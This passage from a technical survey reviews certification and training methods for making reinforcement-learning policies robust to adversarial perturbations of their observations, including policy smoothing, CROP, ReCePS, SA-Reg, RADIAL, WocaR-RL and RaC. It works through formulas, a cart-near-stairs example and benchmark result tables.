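Suppose the cart brakes when its first noisy reading is low and keeps going when it is high. The adversary watches the cart and uses its budget to shift the second reading only if the cart keeps going. The second reading is then centered on the true distance for some values of the first noise and on a false distance for others. The two readings together no longer follow a Gaussian around a single shifted point, so the worst set of readings may have a complicated shape.

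Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with what they call an adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma. It covers adversaries that know the true state and the full history, including all earlier noise.

1. Remove the adversary's own randomness. A randomized adversary is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these does as much harm as the mixture.
2. Compare how likely a given run is with and without the attack. The probabilities of the environment's transitions and the agent's actions appear in both numbers and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the noise and the shifts.
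3. At the last step, let the adversary spend whatever budget remains. The past is settled by then, so its last shift is a fixed vector, and a longer shift can only lower the worst-case probability.
4. Merge the last two shifts into one. The budget spent so far determines their combined length. Because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, only this length matters, so the adversary might as well put it all into one coordinate at the earlier step.
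5. Repeat the merging until the whole budget B sits in one coordinate at the first step. No noise has occurred before that step, so there is nothing for the adversary to react to and the ordinary proof applies.

The formula for a single reading therefore holds for a whole episode. If the smoothed policy reaches a reward threshold with probability p without an attack, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) against any adversary whose changes over the episode have a total ℓ₂ norm of at most B.

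| Probability without an attack | B/σ = 0.5 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. An attack with B/σ = 0.5 lowers the guaranteed probability to Φ(1.645 − 0.5), or about 0.87, and one with B/σ = 2 lowers it to Φ(1.645 − 2), or about 0.36.

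In practice, an adversary can usually do more harm by waiting until the cart is next to the stairs than by using the whole perturbation budget at the first step. The lemma, however, covers the worst combination of environment and policy, and Kumar and colleagues construct one in which a single perturbation does exactly as much harm as the bound allows. An equivalent example for the cart is a one-step episode in which the true distance is 10 m and the cart earns its reward if the noisy reading is below 10.33 m. The cart earns the reward 95 percent of the time without an attack, and 87 percent of the time if the adversary adds 0.1 m. A better bound would therefore need some knowledge of the environment or the policy.

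### From probabilities to expected reward

We have to estimate p by running the smoothed policy, and this limits the certificate. Suppose the cart succeeds in all of 10,000 episodes. With 95 percent confidence, p is then at least 0.9997, and the guaranteed probability of success under attack falls to one half at B = 3.43σ. If the cart succeeded in all of a million episodes, this value of B would rise only to 4.53σ.

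We can bound the expected reward by applying the formula to many thresholds, because the expected value of a nonnegative reward is the area under the graph of the probability of earning more than x, plotted against x. Suppose the cart earns 50 points for reaching the middle of the hall and another 50 for reaching the far door, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.95. Its expected reward is 50 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.95 = 97. At B/σ = 1, the guaranteed probabilities are 0.908 and 0.741, so the expected reward is at least 82. At B/σ = 2, it is at least 49.

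The estimates for the different thresholds have to be valid simultaneously. Kumar and colleagues use a standard inequality that puts a band of equal width around the whole estimated curve. With 10,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence, the band extends 0.014 to either side. This is wider than necessary near p = 1, where small differences matter most. If the policy reached a threshold in every episode, the band gives p = 0.986 for that threshold, whereas estimating each of 200 thresholds separately and correcting for the number of estimates gives about 0.999. For CartPole, the 200-step pole-balancing task from the CARRL experiments, the separate estimates gave slightly better certificates.

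### Budgets per step and per episode

Many other certificates limit the change at each step, and converting such a limit to an episode budget is costly. An ℓ₂ limit of ε at each of T steps allows a budget of

B = ε√T.

A per-step limit of 0.1 over 200 steps therefore requires a certificate for B = 1.41. With σ = 0.2, B/σ is 7.1, and a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 without an attack is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only 3 in 100 million under attack. Guaranteeing 0.87 would require σ = 2.8, which is 28 times the largest change the adversary can make at any step. Few policies would still work with that much noise.

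The numbers are worse for images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one brightness level out of 255 is a change of norm 0.33. Doing this in all 250 frames of an episode takes a budget of 5.2.

The loss occurs because the proof allows for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. Kumar and colleagues found a case where this is far too pessimistic. In the video game Pong, their certificate was useful for a single round of about 100 steps but worthless for a full game, in which a player needs 21 goals to win. The rounds are nearly independent, so an adversary has to attack each one separately to lower the score much. The budget this requires grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow.

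### What the certificate covers

The proof does not use the Markov property, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the second step whether they depend on the current state or on the entire past. They also cancel whether the agent receives the state or only a camera image. The bound therefore applies to POMDPs and to policies with memory, and computing it requires many runs of the smoothed policy but no beliefs. These runs must have the same transition probabilities as the real task, so 10,000 runs in a simulator certify the policy only for that simulator. The adversary must also choose its change before it learns the noise for that step. If it can predict the random number generator, it can cancel the noise, and the guarantee no longer holds.

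The certificate applies only to the policy with noise, which may behave differently from the original. Suppose a badly trained cart accelerates toward the stairs if its distance reading is within 1 mm of 3.7 m, and brakes otherwise. With σ = 0.2 m, a noisy reading falls in that 2 mm band at most 0.4 percent of the time, so the smoothed policy brakes reliably. Without the noise, an adversary that can set the reading to 3.7 m can make the cart accelerate every time. The certificate therefore no longer applies if an operator switches off the noise after certification, for example to make the cart move less jerkily.

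Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, one-round Pong, the road-crossing game Freeway, and Mountain Car, where a car has 999 steps to get up a hill. They trained the policies with noise and computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95 percent confidence. On Pong and CartPole, the smoothed policy's certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack, for some attack budgets. This is a strong result because the certified reward is guaranteed against every adversary within the budget, while the undefended policy faced only one.

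The attack saved its perturbation budget for steps where the wrong action would do serious damage. It harmed the smoothed policies much less than the certificates allow, but the results do not establish whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on a noise sample that the adversary cannot predict.

### CROP

The CROP framework by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu from the one behind TASC) contains three methods, which certify different quantities for two smoothed policies.

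The first method certifies single actions. At each step, the agent computes its Q-values for 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, averages them, and takes the action with the highest average. If we rescale the averages so that the possible range runs from 0 to 1, and call the best two q₁ and q₂, the action cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

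With σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, r is 0.147, or about 0.13 after allowing for sampling error. Increasing σ raises r directly, but the added noise also tends to bring the two averages closer together, which lowers r. On Freeway, a policy trained with RADIAL had its largest radius, 1.6, at σ = 1. Policies trained with the SA-MDP penalty of Zhang and colleagues had radii above 2.0 at σ = 4. On Pong, suitable values of σ were only 0.01 to 0.03.

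In Pong, the radius was large when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and small when the ball was moving away or had left the screen. A small radius is harmless at those times because the agent's action hardly matters. This supports certifying reward instead of actions.

Averaging also takes time. Wu and colleagues report 2 to 9 seconds for 10,000 evaluations of the network. A cart moving at 10 m/s would travel at least 20 m before its next decision.

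The second method bounds the reward of a whole episode, and uses one noise sample per step, as policy smoothing does. It converts the per-step limit to ε√H for an episode of H steps. One version bounds the expected reward by

average reward − (highest − lowest possible reward) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ.

This version gives 0.55 for a task with a reward of 0 or 1, a success rate of 0.95 and ε√H/σ = 0.5, while Kumar's formula gives 0.87. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this version too loose for practical use.

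The other version bounds a percentile of the reward under attack. When ε√H/σ = 1, for example, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. With 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, the method gives a bound only for ε up to about 0.15σ, because larger values require a percentile too low to estimate from that sample.

Wu and colleagues state that these bounds don't apply to an adaptive adversary, because their proof treats the noise sequence as known beforehand. But the percentile bound also follows from Kumar's theorem with B = ε√H, so the same bound holds for adaptive adversaries.

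### Searching the actual environment

CROP's third method again uses the policy that averages Q-values, and runs a tree search like the one in TASC. The search uses certified radii to find the actions that the adversary could induce, and records the lowest total reward instead of checking for unsafe states. It needs no preset list of ε values, because the radii give the ε at which the next action becomes possible. The table shows some results for 200 steps of Freeway, where the agent earns a point for each crossing.

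| Per-step limit ε | Training method | σ | Certified points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | SA-MDP | 0.005 | 3 |
| 0.001 | SA-MDP | larger values | 1 |
| 1.2 | RADIAL | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.2 | RADIAL | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | RADIAL | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | RADIAL | 4.0 | 0 |

An ε of 1.2 over 200 steps corresponds to an episode budget of 17, which is 23 times σ in the third row. No bound of Kumar's type could give a useful number at that budget. The search does better because it examines the consequences of each action in the actual game instead of assuming the worst possible environment. For a wide range of ε, the certified reward equaled the reward under a simulated attack, so neither the certificate nor the attack could be improved.

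Like TASC, the search requires a deterministic environment and a single starting state, and its running time is exponential in the worst case. In practice it took from a few hours to five days, and on CartPole and a highway driving task Wu and colleagues searched only 10 steps ahead. On Pong, the search certified a nonzero reward only for small ε and small σ.

The confidence level 1 − α is also easy to mistake for the confidence in the whole certificate. Each state that the adversary could exploit adds another chance of a sampling error, so the confidence in the whole certificate is (1 − α)^N for N such states. Wu and colleagues use α = 0.05 and argue that N is typically small, but the confidence falls to 60 percent at N = 10 and below 8 percent at N = 50. A smaller α would fix this, and dividing it by 1,000 makes each sampling allowance only about 1.8 times as wide.

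### Optimizing over distributions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with a single optimization problem. An attack changes the probability distribution over runs from p to q. The method finds the lowest expected reward among all q within a certain divergence of p. It solves the dual problem, as for the KL ball, but searches over two numbers instead of one. It uses 1,000 episodes to choose these numbers and 10,000 new episodes to evaluate the bound with 99 percent confidence.

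Mu and colleagues calculate the size of the divergence ball by putting the entire budget into the first perturbation "to simplify the analysis". This alone would leave out every adversary that saves some of its budget for later. Kumar's lemma covers these adversaries for observation attacks. It limits how much the probability of any set of runs can change, which in turn limits the divergences that Mu and colleagues use for such attacks.

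The published version, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, covers CartPole with budgets up to 1 and σ of 0.2 or 0.4, and Freeway with budgets up to 0.4 and σ of 0.03 or 0.05. Mu and colleagues report that their method certifies higher rewards than Kumar's at larger budgets, especially on Freeway. The advantage shrank as σ increased.

This advantage in the experiments must come from how the two programs handle limited samples or a limited number of thresholds, not from the divergence itself. In Kumar's worst-case environment, the same push attains the bound for every threshold at once. With unlimited samples, the threshold method therefore gives the best certificate possible from the reward distribution and the budget alone, and a divergence ball that contains all permitted attacks can at best match it. Mu and colleagues also tune a parameter of the divergence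 to get the best certificate. The 99 percent confidence level holds only if this tuning does not use the final 10,000 episodes.

ReCePS also certifies budgets in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all changes. This adds little with Gaussian noise, because Kumar's formula already covers an ℓ₁ budget of the same size (the ℓ₂ norm of a sequence is never larger than its ℓ₁ norm) and gives a stronger guarantee. For p = 0.95 and B/σ = 1, Kumar's formula guarantees 0.74, while the total variation distance used in ReCePS allows a drop of 0.38, to 0.57. The formula printed in ReCePS for this distance contains an error, since it gives 0.32 even for a budget of zero. Li, Panda and Xiang prove the correct version, 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1.

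The extension to actions is more useful. The adversary can replace a limited number of the agent's actions, and the noise is a fixed probability of choosing a different action at each step. This randomization has to come after the adversary's change, or the adversary could override it. Mu and colleagues certified CartPole policies with randomization probabilities of 0.16 and 0.3 against up to 10 changed actions. More randomization made the policy more robust, but deliberately taking a wrong action 16 percent of the time would make a robot unsafe.

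### Training for risk aversion

In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended ReCePS from expected reward to the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ],

where R is the total reward and a more negative β means stronger risk aversion. A policy that earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 9. Its utility is 6.4 at β = −0.3 and 3.3 at β = −0.7. Kumar's thresholds could provide such a bound as well, because they limit the whole distribution of rewards under attack and the utility only goes up if the rewards do.

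Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β on CartPole (σ = 0.2), Lunar Lander (σ = 0.05) and a machine replacement problem (σ = 0.5), then compared their certificates for expected reward and for risk-averse utility. Risk-averse training generally produced higher certificates than ordinary training, even for expected reward. On Lunar Lander, the certified reward rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8. The other two tasks showed a similar rise and fall.

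The machine problem suggests why. The machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last stage of wear. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear exceeds some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8.5. To prevent the repair, an adversary has to lower the reading by a little more than 1.5 if the threshold is 7, but by more than 3.5 if it is 5. If the threshold is too low, the agent repairs the machine almost all the time, and the certificate falls because the policy has a high cost even without an attack.

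This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that CARRL lost reward when its assumed ε was too large. The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because on Lunar Lander and the machine problem the decline appears only at β = −0.8. The Lunar Lander budgets also go up to 1, which is 20 times σ. At that budget, even an outcome with a probability of 0.999999 has a guaranteed probability of practically zero. Any valid certificate must then be close to the lowest reward the noisy policy can get, so differences between policies at large budgets mostly reflect how bad their worst episodes are.

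### Failures that the reward leaves out

In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step on which the pole stays up, so a certificate for reward is also a certificate for safety. In most tasks, a high reward does not ensure safety. If the cart earns 100 points for reaching the far door, it can hit a pedestrian on the way and still earn all 100. A guaranteed 87 percent chance of reaching the door therefore does not limit the number of collisions.

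Researchers sometimes remove penalties for failures from the reward for convenience. Kumar and colleagues dropped the fuel penalty from Mountain Car to get a reward of 0 or 1, so their certificate ignores wasted fuel. Wu and colleagues removed the penalty for losing a ball in one game because their search can discard branches early only if rewards are never negative.

The theorem holds for any yes-or-no property of a run, including "the cart never entered the unsafe set", so it doesn't require a reward. A designer can record that event in the same 10,000 episodes and certify its probability directly, as long as the simulator detects every violation.

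The guarantee may still be too weak for a dangerous machine. If a fall has probability q without an attack, the bound allows an attack to raise that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ). For q = 0.001, the bound is 1.8 percent at B/σ = 1 and 14 percent at B/σ = 2. Even if the cart never falls in 10,000 episodes, the certificate at B/σ = 2 still allows a fall in about one in 13 episodes.

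## Simulation experiments with attacks on observations

Most certificates so far cover only small perturbations, short horizons or policies with added noise. Many researchers therefore estimate the worst case instead of proving a bound on it. They use the estimate during training to make the policy more robust, then attack the finished policy in simulation to see how much reward it loses.

### How much reward a change in actions can cost

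Many of these methods start from a bound by Zhang and colleagues for SA-MDPs, in which the adversary alters only what the agent observes. Under this bound, an attack that hardly changes the agent's actions cannot reduce its reward by much. The change in actions is measured as the total variation distance D between the action probabilities with and without the attack. For example, if the cart brakes with probability 0.9 normally and 0.7 under attack, and steers otherwise, D is 0.2.

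The original bound from 2020 multiplies the largest D in any state by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|, where max|R| is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. This constant is wrong, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou point out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their corrected bound, from September 2026, is

lost reward ≤ 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² × average D.

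The average covers the states the agent visits when nobody attacks it, with less weight on later states. The constant arises because one changed action can turn the best possible future into the worst, which lowers the return by up to 2 max|R|/(1 − γ), and with discounting there are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps at which this can happen.

A small example shows that the original constant is too low. Suppose the cart earns 1 point per step until it falls and loses 1 point per step afterwards. It never falls without an attack, and an attack makes it fall with probability 0.01 at each step, so D is 0.01. With γ = 0.5, the attack costs 0.079 points, which exceeds the original bound of 0.06 but not the corrected bound of 0.08. At γ = 0.99, however, the original and corrected constants are 19,802 and 20,000 times max|R|, so the correction makes little practical difference.

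The size of the constant matters more. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward of an episode lies between −100 max|R| and 100 max|R|, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 max|R|. The bound is lower than this only if the average D is below 0.01, or below 0.005 if rewards are never negative. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 wherever the attack can change the action and 0 elsewhere, so an average below 0.01 means that the attack can change fewer than one decision in 100. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a motor command, a D of 0.01 means the attack moves the average command by only 2.5 percent of a standard deviation. Few policies are that insensitive, so the bound is more useful as a reason to keep D small during training than as a certificate afterward.

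### Penalizing changes in the action

The state-adversarial regularizer (SA-Reg) does this directly by adding λ times the average D to the ordinary training loss, where the weight λ sets how much robustness counts relative to reward. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace D with the KL divergence, which is easier to compute. For Gaussian policies, the KL divergence depends only on the squared shift of the average command relative to the variance of the noise.

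For each state in a training batch, SA-Reg needs the observation within ε that changes the action most. An ordinary gradient search cannot start from the true observation, because the change in action is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use bounds on the network's output, which give an upper limit on the penalty without a search.

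SA-Reg penalizes a switch between two good actions as much as a switch to a disastrous one. RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues present in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes the consequences into account. For a Q-network, it uses interval bounds on each action's value over all permitted observations. If a is the chosen action, every other action y adds the penalty

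max{0, Q(a) − Q(y)} × max{0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + margin},

where the margin is half of Q(a) − Q(y). Suppose steering is worth 4 points, with bounds of 3 and 5. Braking is worth 3.8, with an upper bound of 4.8, and adds only 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, because it is nearly as good as steering. Accelerating is worth 1, with an upper bound of 2. It adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 even though the adversary cannot yet induce it, because the gap of 1 between the bounds is smaller than the margin of 1.5.

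Continuous motor commands don't allow such a comparison, so RADIAL computes the ordinary training loss with the least favorable probabilities that the network bounds allow. It gives better-than-average actions their lowest possible probability and worse ones their highest.

### Estimating the worst case over an episode

Oikarinen and colleagues also propose a quick test called greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the test considers every action that the network bounds cannot rule out, takes the one with the lowest estimated value, and continues from the resulting state. It follows a single branch of the tree that TASC and CROP search, so its running time grows only linearly with episode length.

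The greedy result can be too high, and so is not a lower bound, because an action that looks harmless now may lead to a worse position later. It can also be too low, because loose network bounds include actions that no perturbation can induce. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with a full tree search on the first 80 frames of Freeway. The two agreed in every episode at three values of ε, but at two others the greedy result was too high in 3 of 40 episodes.

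Their results for the driving game RoadRunner show that the two kinds of test together can establish little. With ε = 1/255, SA-DQN, the Q-network version of SA-Reg, scored 44,300 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes ten gradient steps at each frame to change the action. Its greedy worst-case reward was 0, so the true worst case could be almost anything up to 44,300.

Reacting weakly to false observations is also not enough if the policy takes risks. Suppose one cart drives half a meter from the stairs and another through the middle of the hall. An attack may change their steering by the same small amount, but only the cart near the stairs will fall. WocaR-RL, a method that Liang, Sun and colleagues describe in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, therefore trains a second Q-network, the worst-case critic, to satisfy

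Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where A(s′) contains the actions that the adversary can induce in the next state s′. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value as well as a high ordinary value. WocaR-RL also includes an SA-Reg penalty, which it weights by the difference between the best and the worst action's value in each state. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

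For a policy that picks one definite action in each state, the exact solution of this equation is the worst-case value. If network bounds give a set larger than A(s′), the solution is a lower bound on that value. But the critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so it can overestimate or underestimate the solution. With continuous actions, it also relies on 50 steps of gradient descent to find the worst action, which the search may miss. The samples come from episodes without attacks, which may not include the states that an attacker would steer the agent into. Liang and colleagues found that the estimates rose and fell with the reward under attack during training, but on a different scale, because the algorithm rescales rewards. The estimates are therefore useful for training but do not certify a score.

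### Training against a learned attacker

An adversary that attacks a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP, so reinforcement learning can train it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a second network that takes the true state as input and changes each reading by at most ε. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker must be able to run the agent but doesn't need access to its weights or gradients.

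The training method ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) updates the attacker while the agent stays fixed, then the agent while the attacker stays fixed, and repeats. Against a fixed attacker the agent faces a POMDP, so memory can help. In a small grid world with traps, the attacker could report any of the four cells next to the agent's true position. The agent's policy was computed exactly, without a neural network, yet the attacker repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A finite-state controller with eight memory nodes earned almost the full reward against the same attacker. This does not prove that the controller is robust, because a new attacker could adapt to it.

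In tests from 2021, which are now mainly of historical interest, ATLA worked best when combined with SA-Reg. On the four-legged Ant robot, the lowest score across six kinds of attack at ε = 0.15 was 2,511 for SA-Reg alone, 716 for ATLA with memory, and 3,765 for both together. On HalfCheetah, at the same ε, the lowest scores were 3,028, 2,485 and 4,806.

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL needs half as many training steps as the ATLA methods on three of four robot tasks.

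### Robustness as a constraint

Researchers had noticed that adding SA-Reg to other methods usually helps. Andam and colleagues explain this by proving a bound that contains both the RADIAL loss and the SA-Reg penalty:

lost reward ≤ −(average advantage of the attacked actions) / (1 − γ) + 2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)² × average D.

The advantage A of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in the same state, so it is negative for harmful actions. The first term measures the harm from changed actions in the states the agent normally visits and corresponds to the RADIAL loss. The second term accounts for the other states the attack leads the agent into. A similar bound connects SA-Reg with WocaR-RL.

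All these methods leave the weight λ to the designer, who usually tries several values and keeps the best one fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead fix a tolerance η, the largest fraction of its normal reward that the policy may lose under attack. After each batch of episodes, their algorithm updates the weight by

λ ← max{0, λ + step size × (bound on lost reward − tolerated loss)}.

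The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerated loss and falls once the bound is below it. They call this approach RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the SA-Reg bound, and RaC-Radial uses the bound above. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case reward never fall from one policy update to the next.

The experiments tested eight methods on three MuJoCo robots, with 2 million training steps each. Each policy faced 2,328 trained attackers with different settings, from three families. Robust Sarsa (RS) learns the value of each action and chooses the observation that leads to the worst one. SA-RL is the learned attack from ATLA, and PA-AD is a learned attack that also uses the policy's network. All three can change each reading by up to ε at every step, and unlike in a temporally coupled attack, successive changes do not have to be related. The table gives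 the score without an attack and then the score under the most harmful family.

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
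| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL without SA-Reg | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved the scores of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL under attack on every robot. The very low scores of WocaR-RL without SA-Reg don't reflect the original method, which includes a weighted form of the SA-Reg penalty. RaC-SA had the highest score under attack on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Radial had the highest on the other two robots.

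The trained policies did not stay within their tolerances. On Hopper, RaC-SA had a tolerance of 20 percent but lost 53 percent of its score. The algorithm omits some terms of the bound and estimates the largest reward from observed episodes, so the constraint is only approximate. The full bound is also hard to satisfy. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 20 percent requires an average D of at most 0.001, so training may well have ended with the constraint still violated.

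Two evaluation choices make the scores look better than a safety engineer would want. Andam and colleagues selected the policy for each method partly by how well it did under attack, so the table shows good training runs rather than typical ones. They also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A robot that earns 5,000 in 80 percent of episodes and nothing in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 5,000. The interquartile mean makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but it can hide the episodes in which the robot falls.

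### Attacks that raise the reward

If safety is a separate constraint, the most dangerous attack may be one that increases the reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that such an attack on the best safe policy must violate the constraint. The best safe policy has the highest reward among all policies whose expected cost is within the limit. Under attack, the agent behaves like some other policy, and if that policy earns more reward, its expected cost must exceed the limit.

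Suppose the cart receives more reward the sooner it arrives, and the fastest route runs along the stairs. An attacker alters the cart's observations so that it appears 20 cm farther from the edge than it is. The cart then drives closer to the stairs and arrives earlier. An operator who monitors only reward will see unusually high reward, even though the risk of a fall has increased.

Liu and colleagues propose a maximum-reward attack, which looks for the observation that leads to the action with the highest expected reward, and a maximum-cost attack, which aims directly for safety violations. Ordinary attacks, which lower the reward, don't always cause such violations. For example, a cart that stops in the middle of the hall earns no reward but doesn't fall.

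If a more rewarding but unsafe policy exists, the best safe policy also has an expected cost equal to the limit, because the agent can gain reward by using the unsafe policy occasionally until it reaches that limit. Any attack that raises the expected cost then causes a violation. Designers can create some margin by training with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Liu and colleagues also bound the cost under attack, but loosely. Suppose an attack can change the action probabilities in any state by at most D = 0.001, and each step costs at most 1. At γ = 0.99, their bound allows an additional cost of about 28, while the largest possible total is 100. The corrected SA-MDP bound, which also holds for cost in place of reward, gives 20.

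As a defense, they train the policy on episodes in which their two attackers corrupt the observations. They report that in simulated control tasks, this training helps the policy keep to its constraint under attack.

The constraint in the 2026 RaC methods does not address this problem, because it limits only lost reward, and an attack that raises the reward satisfies it. SA-Reg offers some protection because it discourages every change in the action, whether it affects reward or cost. The penalties in RADIAL and WocaR-RL count only reward. The epigraph method for robust constrained MDPs limits the worst-case cost, but it assumes that the agent observes the true state. A natural next step would be to bound the cost under observation attacks and give that bound its own self-adjusting weight.

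### Planning for every state that fits the observations

The methods above train a policy to react less to false observations. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) instead lets the agent work out which true states are possible. Suppose the cart's distance reading may be off by up to 1 m and shows 5 m to the stairs, so the true distance is between 4 and 6 m. After the cart drives 1 m forward, the true distance is between 3 and 5 m. If the next reading is again 5 m, that reading alone would allow 4 to 6 m, but only 4 to 5 m fits both readings.

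For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value over all states in this set, and takes the action for which this value is highest. CARRL uses a similar rule, but considers only the latest observation and applies it only after training. Sun and Zheng also use their rule during training, both to choose actions and to compute the values that the Q-function should learn.

During training, the algorithm needs access to the true states and at least an estimate of the attack size ε. Tracking the set exactly also requires knowing which transitions are possible. For larger problems, Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network to predict possible states. For video games, they use a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise from images, to produce several plausible clean frames without needing ε. These approximate sets may not contain the true state, so the minimum over them may not be the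 worst case.

Training may also fail to converge, because the policy and the attack both change with the Q-function. This fits the finding that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. Sun and Zheng bound the loss relative to an unattacked agent, but at γ = 0.99 the bound contains a factor of 19,900 and another that grows with the number of states, so it is far too loose for certification.

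In Pong with ε = 15/255, Sun and Zheng's agent scored 19.3 out of 21 under the PA-AD attack, while SA-DQN and WocaR-RL lost almost every point. The diffusion model accounts for most of this result, since it scored 18.8 even with an ordinary Q-network. Combining the belief with the worst-case rule mattered more in a continuous grid world with ε = 0.5. Under the PGD attack, the full method scored 176, the belief alone 46, and the worst-case rule alone −71. Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could exploit the belief.

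In a follow-up from November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng examined whether the robustness comes from the training or from the rule the agent uses afterward. They trained Q-functions with worst-case and with ordinary learning targets, and tested each with both the worst-case rule and the ordinary rule of taking the highest-value action. The table shows average scores over five training runs in a continuous grid world with ε = 0.25. The attacker tried 32 false observations at each step and chose the most harmful.

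| Learning target | Rule after training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | 4.4 | −15.4 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4.6 | −17.0 |

Almost all the protection comes from the rule applied after training, which supports CARRL's approach. On CartPole, the rule worked even with an ordinary Q-network that had no robust training. With ε = 0.05, this network kept its full score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations. With the ordinary rule, it averaged 291 and 300, respectively.

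The experiments rely on strong assumptions. Training uses the true current and next states, and the agent is given ε. In the continuous grid world and CartPole, the agent also needs the exact equations of motion, both in training and afterward, to compute a box that always contains the true state. But the program evaluates the Q-function at only 9 or 16 points of the box, so it can miss a lower value between them. Bounds on the network's output over the whole box could prevent this, but they would make the agent more cautious.

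Too much caution hurts performance even on a 5 × 5 grid where the attacker can report the agent's position as any cell next to the true one. Without an attack, the ordinary agent scored about 7 points, while the fully worst-case agent scored −687. The worst-case agent could rarely determine its exact cell, and in 70 percent of episodes it wandered until the 1,000-step limit because every route to the goal looked risky from at least one of the cells it might be in.

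### When a better attack lowers the score

A policy that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. The best-documented examples are older results in which researchers attacked the same policy in several ways with the same ε. The table compares the lowest score under the weaker attacks with the score under a stronger, learned attack. The first two rows are from the 2021 ATLA paper, and the rest are from Liang and colleagues.

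| Policy and task | ε | Weaker attacks | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| SA-Reg, Ant | 0.15 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| SA-DQN, Freeway | 3/255 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| RADIAL, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 8,476 | 1,290 |

Before the learned attack existed, the Walker2d policy appeared to have a worst case of about 3,700. The learned attack lowered the score to 2,908 by finding a more harmful sequence of changes, with no larger budget and no additional sensors to corrupt. Both scores are only upper limits on the worst case, as any attack result is. RADIAL would also have looked far safer if it had been tested only with PGD, under which it scored 38,576 on RoadRunner.

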